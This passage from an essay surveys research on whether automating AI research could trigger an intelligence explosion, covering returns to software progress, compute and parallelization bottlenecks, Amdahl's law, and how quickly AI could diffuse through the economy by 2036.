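A harder problem is how to account for intelligence. Making AI cheaper to run produces more researchers of the same quality, which Ord prefers to call a labour explosion. He regards the equation as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that was more productive. Ho and Whitfill are less sure whether including intelligence would raise or lower r. More intelligence might help research far more than additional researchers would, which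 would raise r. But intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than computing efficiency, so an estimate of r that measured output in intelligence would be lower.

Finally, researchers have tested equations of this form on economies whose inputs grow by a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion would multiply those inputs many times over within a few years. Taken literally, the equation implies that enough researchers could make unlimited software progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill conclude that further statistical analysis of old data would add little, and propose experiments instead. For example, a company could randomly assign its researchers different computing budgets and compare how many useful ideas each group found.

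### Before automation is complete

The derivation assumes that AI already does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, state a version of the condition that also covers partial automation. They use elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. A 1% rise in software quality affects the speed of improvement directly, because later ideas are harder or easier to find, and indirectly, because it makes AI more capable, which helps with research. If the two effects total more than 1%, progress accelerates without more staff or computing power. In the notation used above, the direct effect is 1−β and the indirect effect under full automation is λ, so the condition is again λ > β. The indirect effect is weaker while AI does only part of the research.

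Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them imply a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. So the feedback is currently too weak, but they also find that it has been getting stronger, and they don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. The estimate depends on engineers' self-reports and concerns research in which people still do much of the work.

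In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI drops the assumption that many weak researchers can replace a strong one. He points out that the standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on those tasks.

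An intelligence explosion requires the rates of return on efficiency and capability to both be above 1, because a high return on one can't make up for a low return on the other. If only efficiency improves fast enough, AI does its own tasks in enormous volume, but the tasks left to people hold back the rest of the research. If only capability improves fast enough, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks, so the automated workforce doesn't grow.

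Capability seems to be improving fast enough for automated AI research to speed itself up. Tadepalli combines METR's measurements of task horizons with the spread of task lengths in its tests, and infers that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. Attributing 46% of the growth in horizons to software, he estimates the return on capability at 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

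The return on efficiency corresponds to r in the standard equation, except that Tadepalli mainly measures the efficiency of running AI, which determines the number of automated researchers. His central estimate is that efficiency grows at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year and research staff at 0.86, so r is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The 0.92 figure draws on four estimates. One tracks how much less computing power AI needs to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science. It is 1.17 a year, which alone would put r at 1.36, but it comes from a few models over a short period. The other three concern the efficiency of training and lower the combined figure.

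Tadepalli then drew random values for all his inputs from their plausible ranges, 200,000 times. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. He stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges he chose to span the published evidence, and his model leaves out the computing power that training and experiments need. The draws are more useful for identifying which measurements matter. Learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. An explosion occurred in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Learning how fast task horizons grow would remove almost none of the uncertainty, although public forecasts of AI rely heavily on that trend.

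### Davidson and Houlden's forecast

The size of an intelligence explosion depends on r, on how much progress speeds up when automation is first complete, and on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, combined ranges for all three in a simulation for Forethought. They took r to be about 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Assuming AI fully automates AI research, they estimated a chance of about 60% that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that they would compress more than ten years into the same period. A year of progress here means a recent year's gains from software and hardware together.

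Their 60% is compatible with Tadepalli's 49% because the two figures describe different events. Tadepalli asks whether acceleration sustains itself, and progress can be very fast for a while even if it doesn't. Suppose full automation immediately made software progress five times faster, but d was −0.1. The pace would fall to 2.6 times today's by the end of the first year, but that year would still produce about three and a half years of software progress at today's pace. An r below 1 therefore wouldn't rule out sudden change in the world.

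The weakest input is probably the limit on how far software can improve. The authors estimated it by interviewing people about how AI might become more efficient than the human brain and how large they guessed the gains would be. In an online reply to a critic, one of the authors agreed that the true uncertainty was much larger than the simulation allowed, and that a wider range would put more probability on really dramatic explosions. This affects the 20% estimate for ten years of progress more than the 60% estimate for three, because ten years of progress would bring software much closer to that limit.

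## What could slow or stop the acceleration

The simplest form of the growth equation has one input, research labour. AI research also uses computing power, data and time, and it still includes tasks that only people can do. If AI multiplied the labour a thousandfold while one of these stayed scarce, progress might speed up far less than the equation implies, or might stop accelerating.

### Computing power for experiments

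Testing an idea for a better algorithm usually requires training a model, which uses computing power. In a software intelligence explosion the stock of hardware stays roughly fixed, so a growing number of automated researchers would have to share it. The additional researchers might get more out of each experiment by designing it better or by trying ideas on small models first, but they might also just end up waiting for the same chips.

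The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is 2 and computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to staff, the company will use about 2% more computing power per employee. When σ is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but when σ is below 1, the scarce input limits how much the company can produce.

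In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu include σ in the growth equation. To see its effect, suppose computing power and labour have equal weight, and labour grows while computing power stays at 1.

| Labour | Total research effort if σ = 2 | Total research effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 30 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 2,550 | just under 2 |

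With σ at 0.5, no amount of labour can more than double research effort. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion. With σ above 1, r must exceed 1, which is the familiar condition. With σ at exactly 1, the threshold for r is higher, at 3 if labour has a third of the weight and computing power two-thirds.

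Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, comparing computing power per employee with the price of computing power relative to wages. Computing power became much cheaper, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The resulting σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so by this estimate a fixed stock of chips would not prevent an explosion.

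They then assumed instead that a useful experiment has to grow with the leading models, so the input that matters is the number of experiments a company can run at close to full scale. That number is its research computing power divided by the computing power it uses to train its models. Models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though chips got cheaper. Under this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

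The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments remain informative as models get bigger. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. Adding the size of training runs to the analysis lowered the estimate from 2.58 to about zero, which counts against the first version, because the estimate should not have changed if computing power alone were the right measure.

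However, the second version rests on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they set it at one-third of training computing power for every company and every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of full-scale experiments constant by assumption. It also means the analysis uses training computing power to explain a quantity calculated from it, so the very close fit is weak support.

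Improving algorithms would not by itself remove the limit, because more efficient training reduces the computing power needed for experiments and full-scale runs in the same proportion. Better extrapolation from small runs to large ones might remove it. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, and that further research could plausibly improve these predictions. If automated researchers kept getting better at this, they could run more useful experiments on the same hardware. They could also turn to methods that need fewer experiments. But automated researchers also need computing power to operate and to train their successors, and Cunningham and colleagues treat a shortage for any of these three uses as a possible bottleneck.

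### Tasks that AI cannot do

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job. If AI does a fraction f of the work S times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/S).

If AI makes 90% of the work in AI research ten times faster, research as a whole goes 5.3 times faster. If it makes that part a hundred times faster, the whole goes 9.2 times faster. Even with unlimited speed the gain cannot exceed tenfold, because the remaining tenth of the work takes as long as before. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies this principle, known as Amdahl's law, to science in general. In its example, speeding up 40% of the work ninetyfold makes the whole only about 65% faster. Duraisamy calls the analysis simplistic, since the proportions may change.

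The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that how much AI accelerates a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Amdahl's law shows why the share can matter more than the productivity. If AI does 90% of the work a hundred times faster, the work as a whole gets done 9.2 times faster. Making the AI a thousand times faster instead would raise that only to 9.9 times, while keeping it at a hundred times faster but extending it to 99% of the work would raise it to 50 times.

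The main reply to Amdahl's law is that the share of work left to people does not have to stay fixed. Each time that share shrinks tenfold, the maximum gain rises tenfold. In the model Tadepalli uses, every 1% improvement in technology shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by a fixed percentage. If each doubling of the technology level halved that share, and the remaining work took time in proportion, five doublings would raise the maximum gain from 10 to 320. This assumes that the last tasks are no harder to automate than earlier ones. AI models have failed to design useful evaluations for METR, which is some reason to doubt that assumption.

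*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which advances in one research sector make research in other sectors more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedbacks together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, with software research fully automated and 5% of the work automated in other sectors, growth became infinite within six years. Tasks that resist automation do not overturn the result if automation advances fast enough.

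Whether that proviso holds is an empirical question, and Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will stay difficult to automate or how much they will slow research. The result also covers both hardware and software, so it does not show that software alone could produce an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips.

Better chips, and more of them, would relieve the shortage of computing power, but hardware feedback is slower than software feedback. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that better software alone could sustain acceleration at about 50%. The figure is about 65% for better chip technology and about 80% for producing more chips. The paper gives only qualitative reasons for these estimates. If they are roughly right, the feedback most likely to sustain acceleration is also one of the slowest, because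 it depends on building factories.

### Data and feedback

Developers have trained language models largely on internet text and examples written by experts. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Useful expert examples may also run out, because people may struggle to demonstrate tasks that an AI system already does better than they do.

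Developers have partly got around the shortage of training data in mathematics and programming. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training reinforces the approaches that led to correct answers. The model generates its own data this way, limited mainly by computing power. The method needs a check that is fast, cheap and reliable. A computer can run a piece of code in seconds, but a biologist testing a predicted drug target may wait months for a noisy result.

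Much of AI research can be tested automatically. An AI agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the model learns faster. Other parts have no such test, including the choice of which problems are worth a year's work. Ord thinks performance may level off where nobody can score the results automatically, and that unlimited computing power might not help. He also notes that available training data contain little of what people know but cannot put into words. An intelligence explosion could therefore produce AI that is far better than people at programming and mathematics but still worse in other areas. Whether it could start at all would depend on how much of AI research lacks an automatic test.

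### Generation time

Each round of improvement also takes time, and Ord notes that this generation time varies with what researchers are improving. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, improving a model's main training run takes months, and rewriting the scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) can take seconds.

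The growth equation omits generation time and treats progress as continuous, as though every tiny gain in software immediately helped to produce the next. Ord asks what happens when gains arrive in steps. Suppose that each generation takes six months and adds to A the square of its current value. Starting from 1, A rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, then passes 10 trillion after six generations, or three years. In the continuous version of the same rule, A reaches infinity in the first six months.

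In the stepwise version, A never becomes infinite. Ten years contain only twenty generations, each of which adds a finite amount, so their sum is finite. A more extreme rule than squaring would make A far larger but still finite. A would also stay finite if the generations got shorter, as long as they never fell below some minimum length. With a minimum of one day, ten years contain at most about 3,650 generations.

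For A to become infinite by a certain date, infinitely many generations must finish before then, so generation time must shrink towards zero quickly enough. If generations last a half, a quarter and an eighth of a year, and so on, they all fit into one year. But if they last a half, a third and a quarter of a year, and so on, their total length grows without limit, and only finitely many finish by any date. When infinitely many do fit, the size of each improvement hardly matters, and even adding 1 to A each time is enough. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An agent can rewrite its own scaffold very quickly, but it would probably soon run out of improvements if the model itself stayed the same.

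The usual result in his model is growth that outpaces every exponential but stays finite. To see how such growth works, take Ord's continuous example again:

dA/dt = A·log A.

Dividing both sides by A leaves the growth rate of A on the left, which is also the rate of change of log A. So log A grows in proportion to itself, or exponentially. If A starts at 10 and its logarithm doubles every period, A is squared each time, going to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. An ordinary exponential would multiply A by the same factor every period. Yet A is finite at every date, because doubling a finite logarithm always gives another finite one. Ord later discovered that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had favoured this equation for the same reason, even though Kurzweil is closely associated with the idea of a technological singularity.

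Some measures of ability can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. An AI system that fails on one task in a hundred completes an average of about a hundred tasks between failures, and that average is infinite for a system that never fails. Ord argues that METR's task horizon behaves somewhat like this. It could become infinite if a system became perfectly reliable on the kinds of task METR uses, even if the system still lacked creativity or could not learn from experience.

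A minimum generation time also limits growth well before infinity becomes relevant. If each generation improves A by a fixed percentage, the growth rate rises as generations get shorter, then stays high but constant once they reach the minimum length. Ord finds it plausible that growth follows this pattern and that A eventually flattens as it approaches a ceiling. This does not reassure him, because he thinks even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous.

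Training runs are probably the most important potential bottleneck, because they can currently take three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, software quality doubles every two weeks by the time progress is ten times faster. At that rate, a three-month run would have to deliver about six doublings, a 64-fold improvement, unless most of the gains came without a new run. Developers improve existing models by further training, and more efficient methods can shorten the time needed to reach a given level of ability. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go, and that direct evidence is lacking.

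### Limits on working in parallel

Time would matter less if a large workforce could do everything at once. In the growth equation, doubling the number of researchers speeds progress up by the same factor no matter how many there already are.

Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, rejects this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. His example is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds, with each round depending on the one before. An accurate simulation of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. In his model, research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or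 the technology for using them together.

AI research faces this limit in two ways. First, many computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs at once but do not shorten any single run. Shortening a run takes faster chips or some other technical advance. Second, automated researchers must avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine their findings. They should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with identical knowledge and share complete records of their experiments. Trammell expects this to produce a large but limited one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. At present, copies of the same model also tend to share the same biases, and he remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one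 Bohr.

How much this matters depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the growing workforce, the standard result holds and an r above 1 leads to an explosion. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology in general, the explosion comes later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely. Trammell's argument therefore weakens the inference from a high r to an explosion. A low r would still count against an explosion, because growth with a low r does not explode in his model either.

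Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. His model is about adding researchers, but AI could also speed up research by becoming more intelligent or by developing better judgment about which ideas to pursue. Hardly anyone has studied how fast parallelization technology improves. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, for a fixed period and recording when additional agents start to duplicate work.

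### How far software can improve

Even without other obstacles, r must eventually fall below 1 because AI progress will reach computational and physical limits, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. The growth equation does not include these limits. It applies the same rule for diminishing returns at every scale, so progress in the equation can slow down but never stops.

Ord lists several ceilings on an intelligence explosion, some much lower than others. The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible use of the same computing power, and the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows. The higher ceilings are the energy of a single star and the limits of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and would find some predictions intractable. Ord warns against assuming, as some discussions do,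 that an explosion would continue until it reached this last limit. It could also stall much earlier because of some weakness in the AI system that started it.

Measurements taken before growth nears a ceiling are of little help in estimating how high that ceiling is. Ord shows that without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, returns measured over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out growth to infinity, because the answer depends on returns at every later level of A. He treats an r above 1 over some range as limited evidence for an explosion.

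The ceiling on software improvement affects how fast progress can get, as well as where it ends. With Chan and colleagues' values for λ and β, software has to improve about 370-fold before progress is ten times faster than at the start. If software could improve only 100-fold, the pace would never exceed about six times its initial level, even if r stayed the same up to the ceiling. Nobody knows whether the true limit is closer to 100-fold or to many million-fold.

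## From AI capability to the state of the world

A forecaster who learned today that AI would match the best human researchers in March 2031 would still struggle to describe the world in 2036. They wouldn't know how many companies had reorganised around the new systems, whether AI that excels at AI research was also useful in hospitals, or who governed the countries that built it.

### Invention, products and diffusion

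The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that the wider world will change slowly. In their April 2025 paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish four processes. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person or firm deciding to use a product. Diffusion is the broader social process through which use spreads, and it may require new laws, habits and ways of organising firms. In slides on the World Bank's website, Narayanan gives the example of an AI code editor. This product builds on the invention of language models, and its early adopters include individuals making simple apps.

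Each process can go only so fast. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity did little to raise measured productivity. Factory owners who electrified gained little until they redesigned the whole building around a production line, which required different management, hiring and training. Firms could learn how to do this only by experimenting.

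Safety further slows the adoption of AI. The medical software company Epic developed a tool to predict sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which revealed the diagnosis in testing but was no help with a new patient. Self-driving cars have improved through the same kind of feedback as AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. But the cars took more than two decades because developers had to expand road testing gradually to keep it safe.

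Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. A reader could therefore fully accept the models of a software intelligence explosion and still expect the economy to change over decades.

The argument that AI will spread slowly is weaker for the most capable AI. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 joint essay in Asterisk, compares the views of the two people who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* with those of three who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research soon produces superhuman AI. All five expect AI to spread gradually until someone builds "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt and coordinate at least as well as top humans. They also agree that if strong AGI were in use within a decade, the world would not be normal at all. Factories took decades to reorganise because people had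 to work out how to use the new machines, whereas strong AGI could work out for itself how to fit into an existing firm.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody will produce strong AGI in a laboratory. They think it would have to learn from the real world, at the pace the real world allows, so much of the diffusion would already have happened by the time it existed. The other three put their median dates for strong AGI at 2030, 2033 and 2035. If they are right, the history of electricity may be a good guide to the next few years but not to 2036.

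AI can have some effects before it is widely adopted. In a May 2026 essay in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can do harm with AI without waiting for any organisation to adopt it. AI companies also adopt their own products unusually quickly. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that these companies often use new models internally before releasing them. Their research could speed up enormously with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside the companies. Slow adoption by ordinary firms is therefore poor evidence about the pace of progress inside AI companies.

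### How far adoption has got

Every two weeks the U.S. Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they use AI. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Census figures by the consultancy Kent Applied. If the share kept rising by the same number of percentage points a year, every business would use AI by late 2035. If it kept rising by the same percentage a year, that would happen in the spring of 2030. Neither is likely to be exactly right, since the spread of a technology usually slows before it reaches everyone, but the two simplest extrapolations from nearly a year of data differ by more than five years.

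Older figures from the same survey are much lower, partly because the question was narrower. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Much of the surge that appears when the two series are joined comes from this change in wording.

Large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six most recent surveys and found that 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. A national average that counts every business equally therefore understates how many people work somewhere that uses AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) puts the share of firms using AI in the winter of 2025–26 at 18%, or 32% when firms are weighted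 by number of employees.

A firm that uses AI may use it very little. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, 69% of whose firms used AI. The executives' own use averaged only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (The Tribune, 2026) covers small businesses that had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, which are not a national sample. In August 2026, 86% of them used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. A forecast that "most firms will use AI in 2036" could therefore come true whether AI has reorganised most of the economy or managers only use it to edit emails.

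Businesses predict their own AI adoption fairly well six months ahead. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to a U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that TechInformed describes. Their predictions were less accurate in 2023, when they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter and it grew by 14%. Firms looking six months ahead are mostly reporting plans they have already made, and they have no such plans for 2036.

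These figures don't favour *AI 2027* or *AI as Normal Technology* either, because both predicted gradual adoption at this stage. If adoption remains slow, 2036 would be easier to forecast, since most firms would still be organised much as they are now. Forecasters therefore need to know how quickly the economy can absorb AI, as well as when AI will reach a given level of ability.

### Weak links in the economy

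A hospital with unlimited free diagnoses still needs nurses and operating theatres. Economists call such constraints weak links. Charles Jones, whose growth equation underlies the models of automated research, has applied the idea to AI and the whole economy. If different kinds of work are poor substitutes for one another, abundance in one kind raises total output only until the others become scarce.

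The elasticity of substitution, which determines whether chips can hold back AI research, also determines how much this matters. Suppose it is 0.5 between work that AI can do and work it can't, and that the first kind initially accounts for a share s of all spending. If AI makes that work x times as productive and nothing else changes, total output is multiplied by

1 / (1 − s + s/x).

This is the same formula as Amdahl's law, with shares of spending in place of shares of time. If software accounts for 2% of spending and AI made it unlimited and free, output would rise by about 2%. If s is 50%, making that half of the economy ten times as productive raises output by 82%, and a further tenfold improvement raises it by only another 9%. After the first tenfold improvement, the automated half's share of spending falls from 50% to about 9%, because its products are so much cheaper. Narayanan and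 Kapoor similarly argue that once machines do a task, its cost and value drop relative to human labour, and people turn to tasks that machines can't yet do.

These results depend on people staying in their old jobs. If AI took over half the work completely and everyone who had done it could move to the other half, output in this example would quadruple instead of doubling. But a translator may need years to become an electrician, if they ever do, so growth by 2036 depends on how fast people retrain as well as how fast AI advances.

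A doubling of output over ten years adds about 7 percentage points to annual growth, while a gain of 2% adds 0.2 points. A forecast of economic growth therefore depends largely on which tasks AI will still be unable to do. Firms would pay most for those tasks, which gives AI developers a strong incentive to automate them next. Strong AGI could do all the work that people do at a computer, but growth would still be limited by the time it takes to supply buildings, machines and materials.

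The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expect AI to have modest effects. On average, they think it will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over three years, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. Employees, by contrast, expect AI to raise employment by 0.5%. The executives' productivity forecast, less than half a percentage point a year, would be sensible if AI continued to spread through firms as it does now. But it is little guide to a world with strong AGI, which the executives' experience of the past three years gave them no reason to consider.

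### From AI research to other fields

An AI system could do all the work of an AI company and still be of little use to a biologist. Participants in a workshop held by Toner and colleagues disagreed about how likely this is. Some thought that AI able to automate its own development would obviously succeed at many other things, including materials science, manufacturing and running a company. Others thought that developers would first have to collect data and adapt their systems for each field, at considerable cost.

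Part of the disagreement is about sample efficiency, or how well a system learns a new task from limited data. AI companies have many records of how people do AI research, because their own employees do it. They have far fewer records of how an engineer runs a chemical plant, and much of what the engineer knows may not be written down. A system that could learn the job from ten examples would be useful at the plant within weeks. One that needed a hundred thousand would not be useful until somebody collected them, and the companies that own the data might refuse to share it.

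Serial experimentation also slows progress. In many fields even the best experts can't reach an answer by thinking alone, because the result of each experiment determines what to try next. If developing a new battery material takes twelve successive three-month rounds of tests, the work takes three years however many AI systems are planning it. Better planning might halve the number of rounds. An accurate simulation might remove most of them, and automated laboratories could shorten each one, but Toner and colleagues say it's not yet clear how feasible either is in different fields.

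In some fields, what AI can do is limited by what society will permit. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether we let it run large experiments on people. They think we shouldn't and won't, so no improvement in the system itself would make it a complete substitute for a human researcher.

Two worlds could therefore automate AI research on the same day in 2031 and look very different in 2036. With efficient learning and good simulations, five years might be enough for AI to change medicine, energy and manufacturing. Without them, most of that time might be spent gathering data and waiting for results, with spectacular progress in software but little elsewhere. Such a lag would give governments time to respond. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking whether sample efficiency improves as AI research becomes more automated, which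 would give some early evidence of how long the lag might be.

### Which advances come first

Even a complete list of the technologies that will exist in 2036 would not be enough to predict the harm they will do, because that can depend on what already exists when each one arrives. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one patient at a time.

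Faster design can shift the balance toward attackers if delivery doesn't speed up too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that designing a harmful virus takes a year, designing a vaccine takes a year, and delivering the vaccine takes another. An attacker could then design two viruses in the time it takes to counter one. If AI makes all design ten times faster but leaves delivery unchanged, a virus takes about five weeks and a vaccine about thirteen months. The defenders respond much sooner, but the attacker can now design eleven viruses in the time it takes to counter one.

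Chan and colleagues expect less of a mismatch in largely digital fields such as computer security, where attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI. The order of AI advances also matters. If models capable of biological design came out a year before good safeguards against misuse, that year would be dangerous even if both were in place by 2036. AI might also become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it surpassed humans in general, which would give society more time to adapt.

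Chan and colleagues worry that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. In that case, getting there a few months before other states would matter a great deal. Kapoor and Narayanan think a lead of a few months matters little if the benefits of AI take decades to spread. Which country leads in 2031 could therefore be crucial to a forecast of the world in 2036 or nearly irrelevant, depending on how fast AI spreads once it exists.

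### A 2028 arrival and a 2035 arrival

In his essay for Forethought, Ord expects the world to be much like today's if transformative AI arrives in 2028 and very different if it arrives in 2035. In 2028 the United States would probably still have the same president, and Ord would bet that a company had recklessly set off recursive self-improvement.

By 2035 one full US presidential term would have passed and another begun, and nobody knows who would be president. The technology might also be unrecognisable, since Ord notes that the designs behind today's language models didn't exist nine years ago. Over the same period Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States became more isolated and a pandemic spread around the world, and he expects the next nine years could bring a similar amount of change. By then the public could feel very strongly about AI, so laws that are politically impossible in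 2026 might be easy to pass, or already in force.

Ord separates systematic changes that a forecaster can partly anticipate, such as China's effort to build a chip industry, from random drift, such as the pandemic. Because independent shocks partly cancel out, drift over nine years is only about twice as large as drift over two. Systematic changes don't cancel out like this, so they may account for most of the difference between the two worlds.

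Because the date is uncertain, it is therefore also uncertain who will be making the decisions. Kokotajlo's distribution, as Ord reads it, gives a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives during the current presidential term, 35% for the next and 13% for the one after that. The remaining 24% falls in later terms. Someone who planned for the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong administration.

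### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about AI can influence the outcome it predicts, because people can act on it. For example, OpenAI has announced a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The date is partly a plan, because OpenAI decides how much of its money and staff to devote to the goal. Investors who believe the date may also provide the money that makes it achievable.

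Suppose that investors will pay for the necessary data centres only if they think success is more likely than not, and that the chance of success is 80% with the data centres and 20% without. A respected forecaster will then be right whether they announce 80%, because the investors will pay, or 20%, because the investors won't. The facts about the technology are the same in both cases, so they don't determine which forecast to make.

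A warning can make the event it predicts less likely. Suppose the chance of an intelligence explosion by 2036 is 60% if nobody reacts, and each 10 points of announced probability prompts governments and companies to take precautions that lower the true chance by 5 points. Announcing 60% would then bring the true chance down to 30%. Only an announcement of 40% would be accurate, and finding that number requires knowing how strongly people will react, which may be harder to predict than the technology. If developers halted training because of such a warning and no explosion followed, critics could say the warning had been wrong.

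American restrictions on chip exports to China show how a belief about when transformative AI will arrive can change the world it arrives in. Ord says the officials who drafted the controls knew they might push China to build its own chip industry, but were focused on shorter timelines. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, China will have had little time to catch up, but if it arrives in 2035, China will have had 13 years, and the controls may have helped it get ahead.

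Governments can also react to the expectation of an intelligence explosion, even if one never happens. Chan and colleagues warn that if one state seemed about to gain a decisive military advantage from AI, its rivals might threaten or take pre-emptive action. A forecaster who gives an explosion a very low probability therefore still has to consider what governments that give it a high probability might do before 2036.

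### What a forecaster can still count on

Many features of 2036 change slowly, usually because they depend on things that last a long time or take a long time to make.

| Feature of 2036 | Why it is fairly predictable | How AI could disturb it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people at each age above ten | Nearly all of them are already alive | Medical cures, a severe pandemic, changes in migration |
| Power plants in operation | Many run for 30 years or more | Demand from data centres, much cheaper alternatives |
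| Large projects finished by then | Planning and construction often take years | Faster design and permitting, construction robots |
| Homes, roads and railways | Builders replace only a small part of them each year | Little before robots can do much of the construction |
| Dates of scheduled elections | Law or the constitution fixes them | Little, unless a crisis suspends normal government |

Construction times are especially useful for forecasting AI itself. If a reactor takes ten years to plan and build, and nobody has started work on it by the end of 2026, it won't supply electricity in 2036 unless something shortens the process. The same reasoning applies to chip factories. AI might help engineers design a plant in days and complete the permit applications overnight, but officials and courts would still have to consider the applications, and concrete would take just as long to set. Robots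 able to do most construction work would change these forecasts much more, but they would have to come from factories that mostly don't exist yet.

Power plants are predictable in a more limited way. If plants last 40 years and their ages are evenly spread, a quarter of today's capacity will retire over the next ten years. If demand stays flat, the surviving plants will provide three-quarters of capacity in 2036. But if demand from data centres and other new uses doubles total capacity, more than 60% of it will be new, and a forecaster who correctly counted every surviving plant would still know little about the system as a whole.

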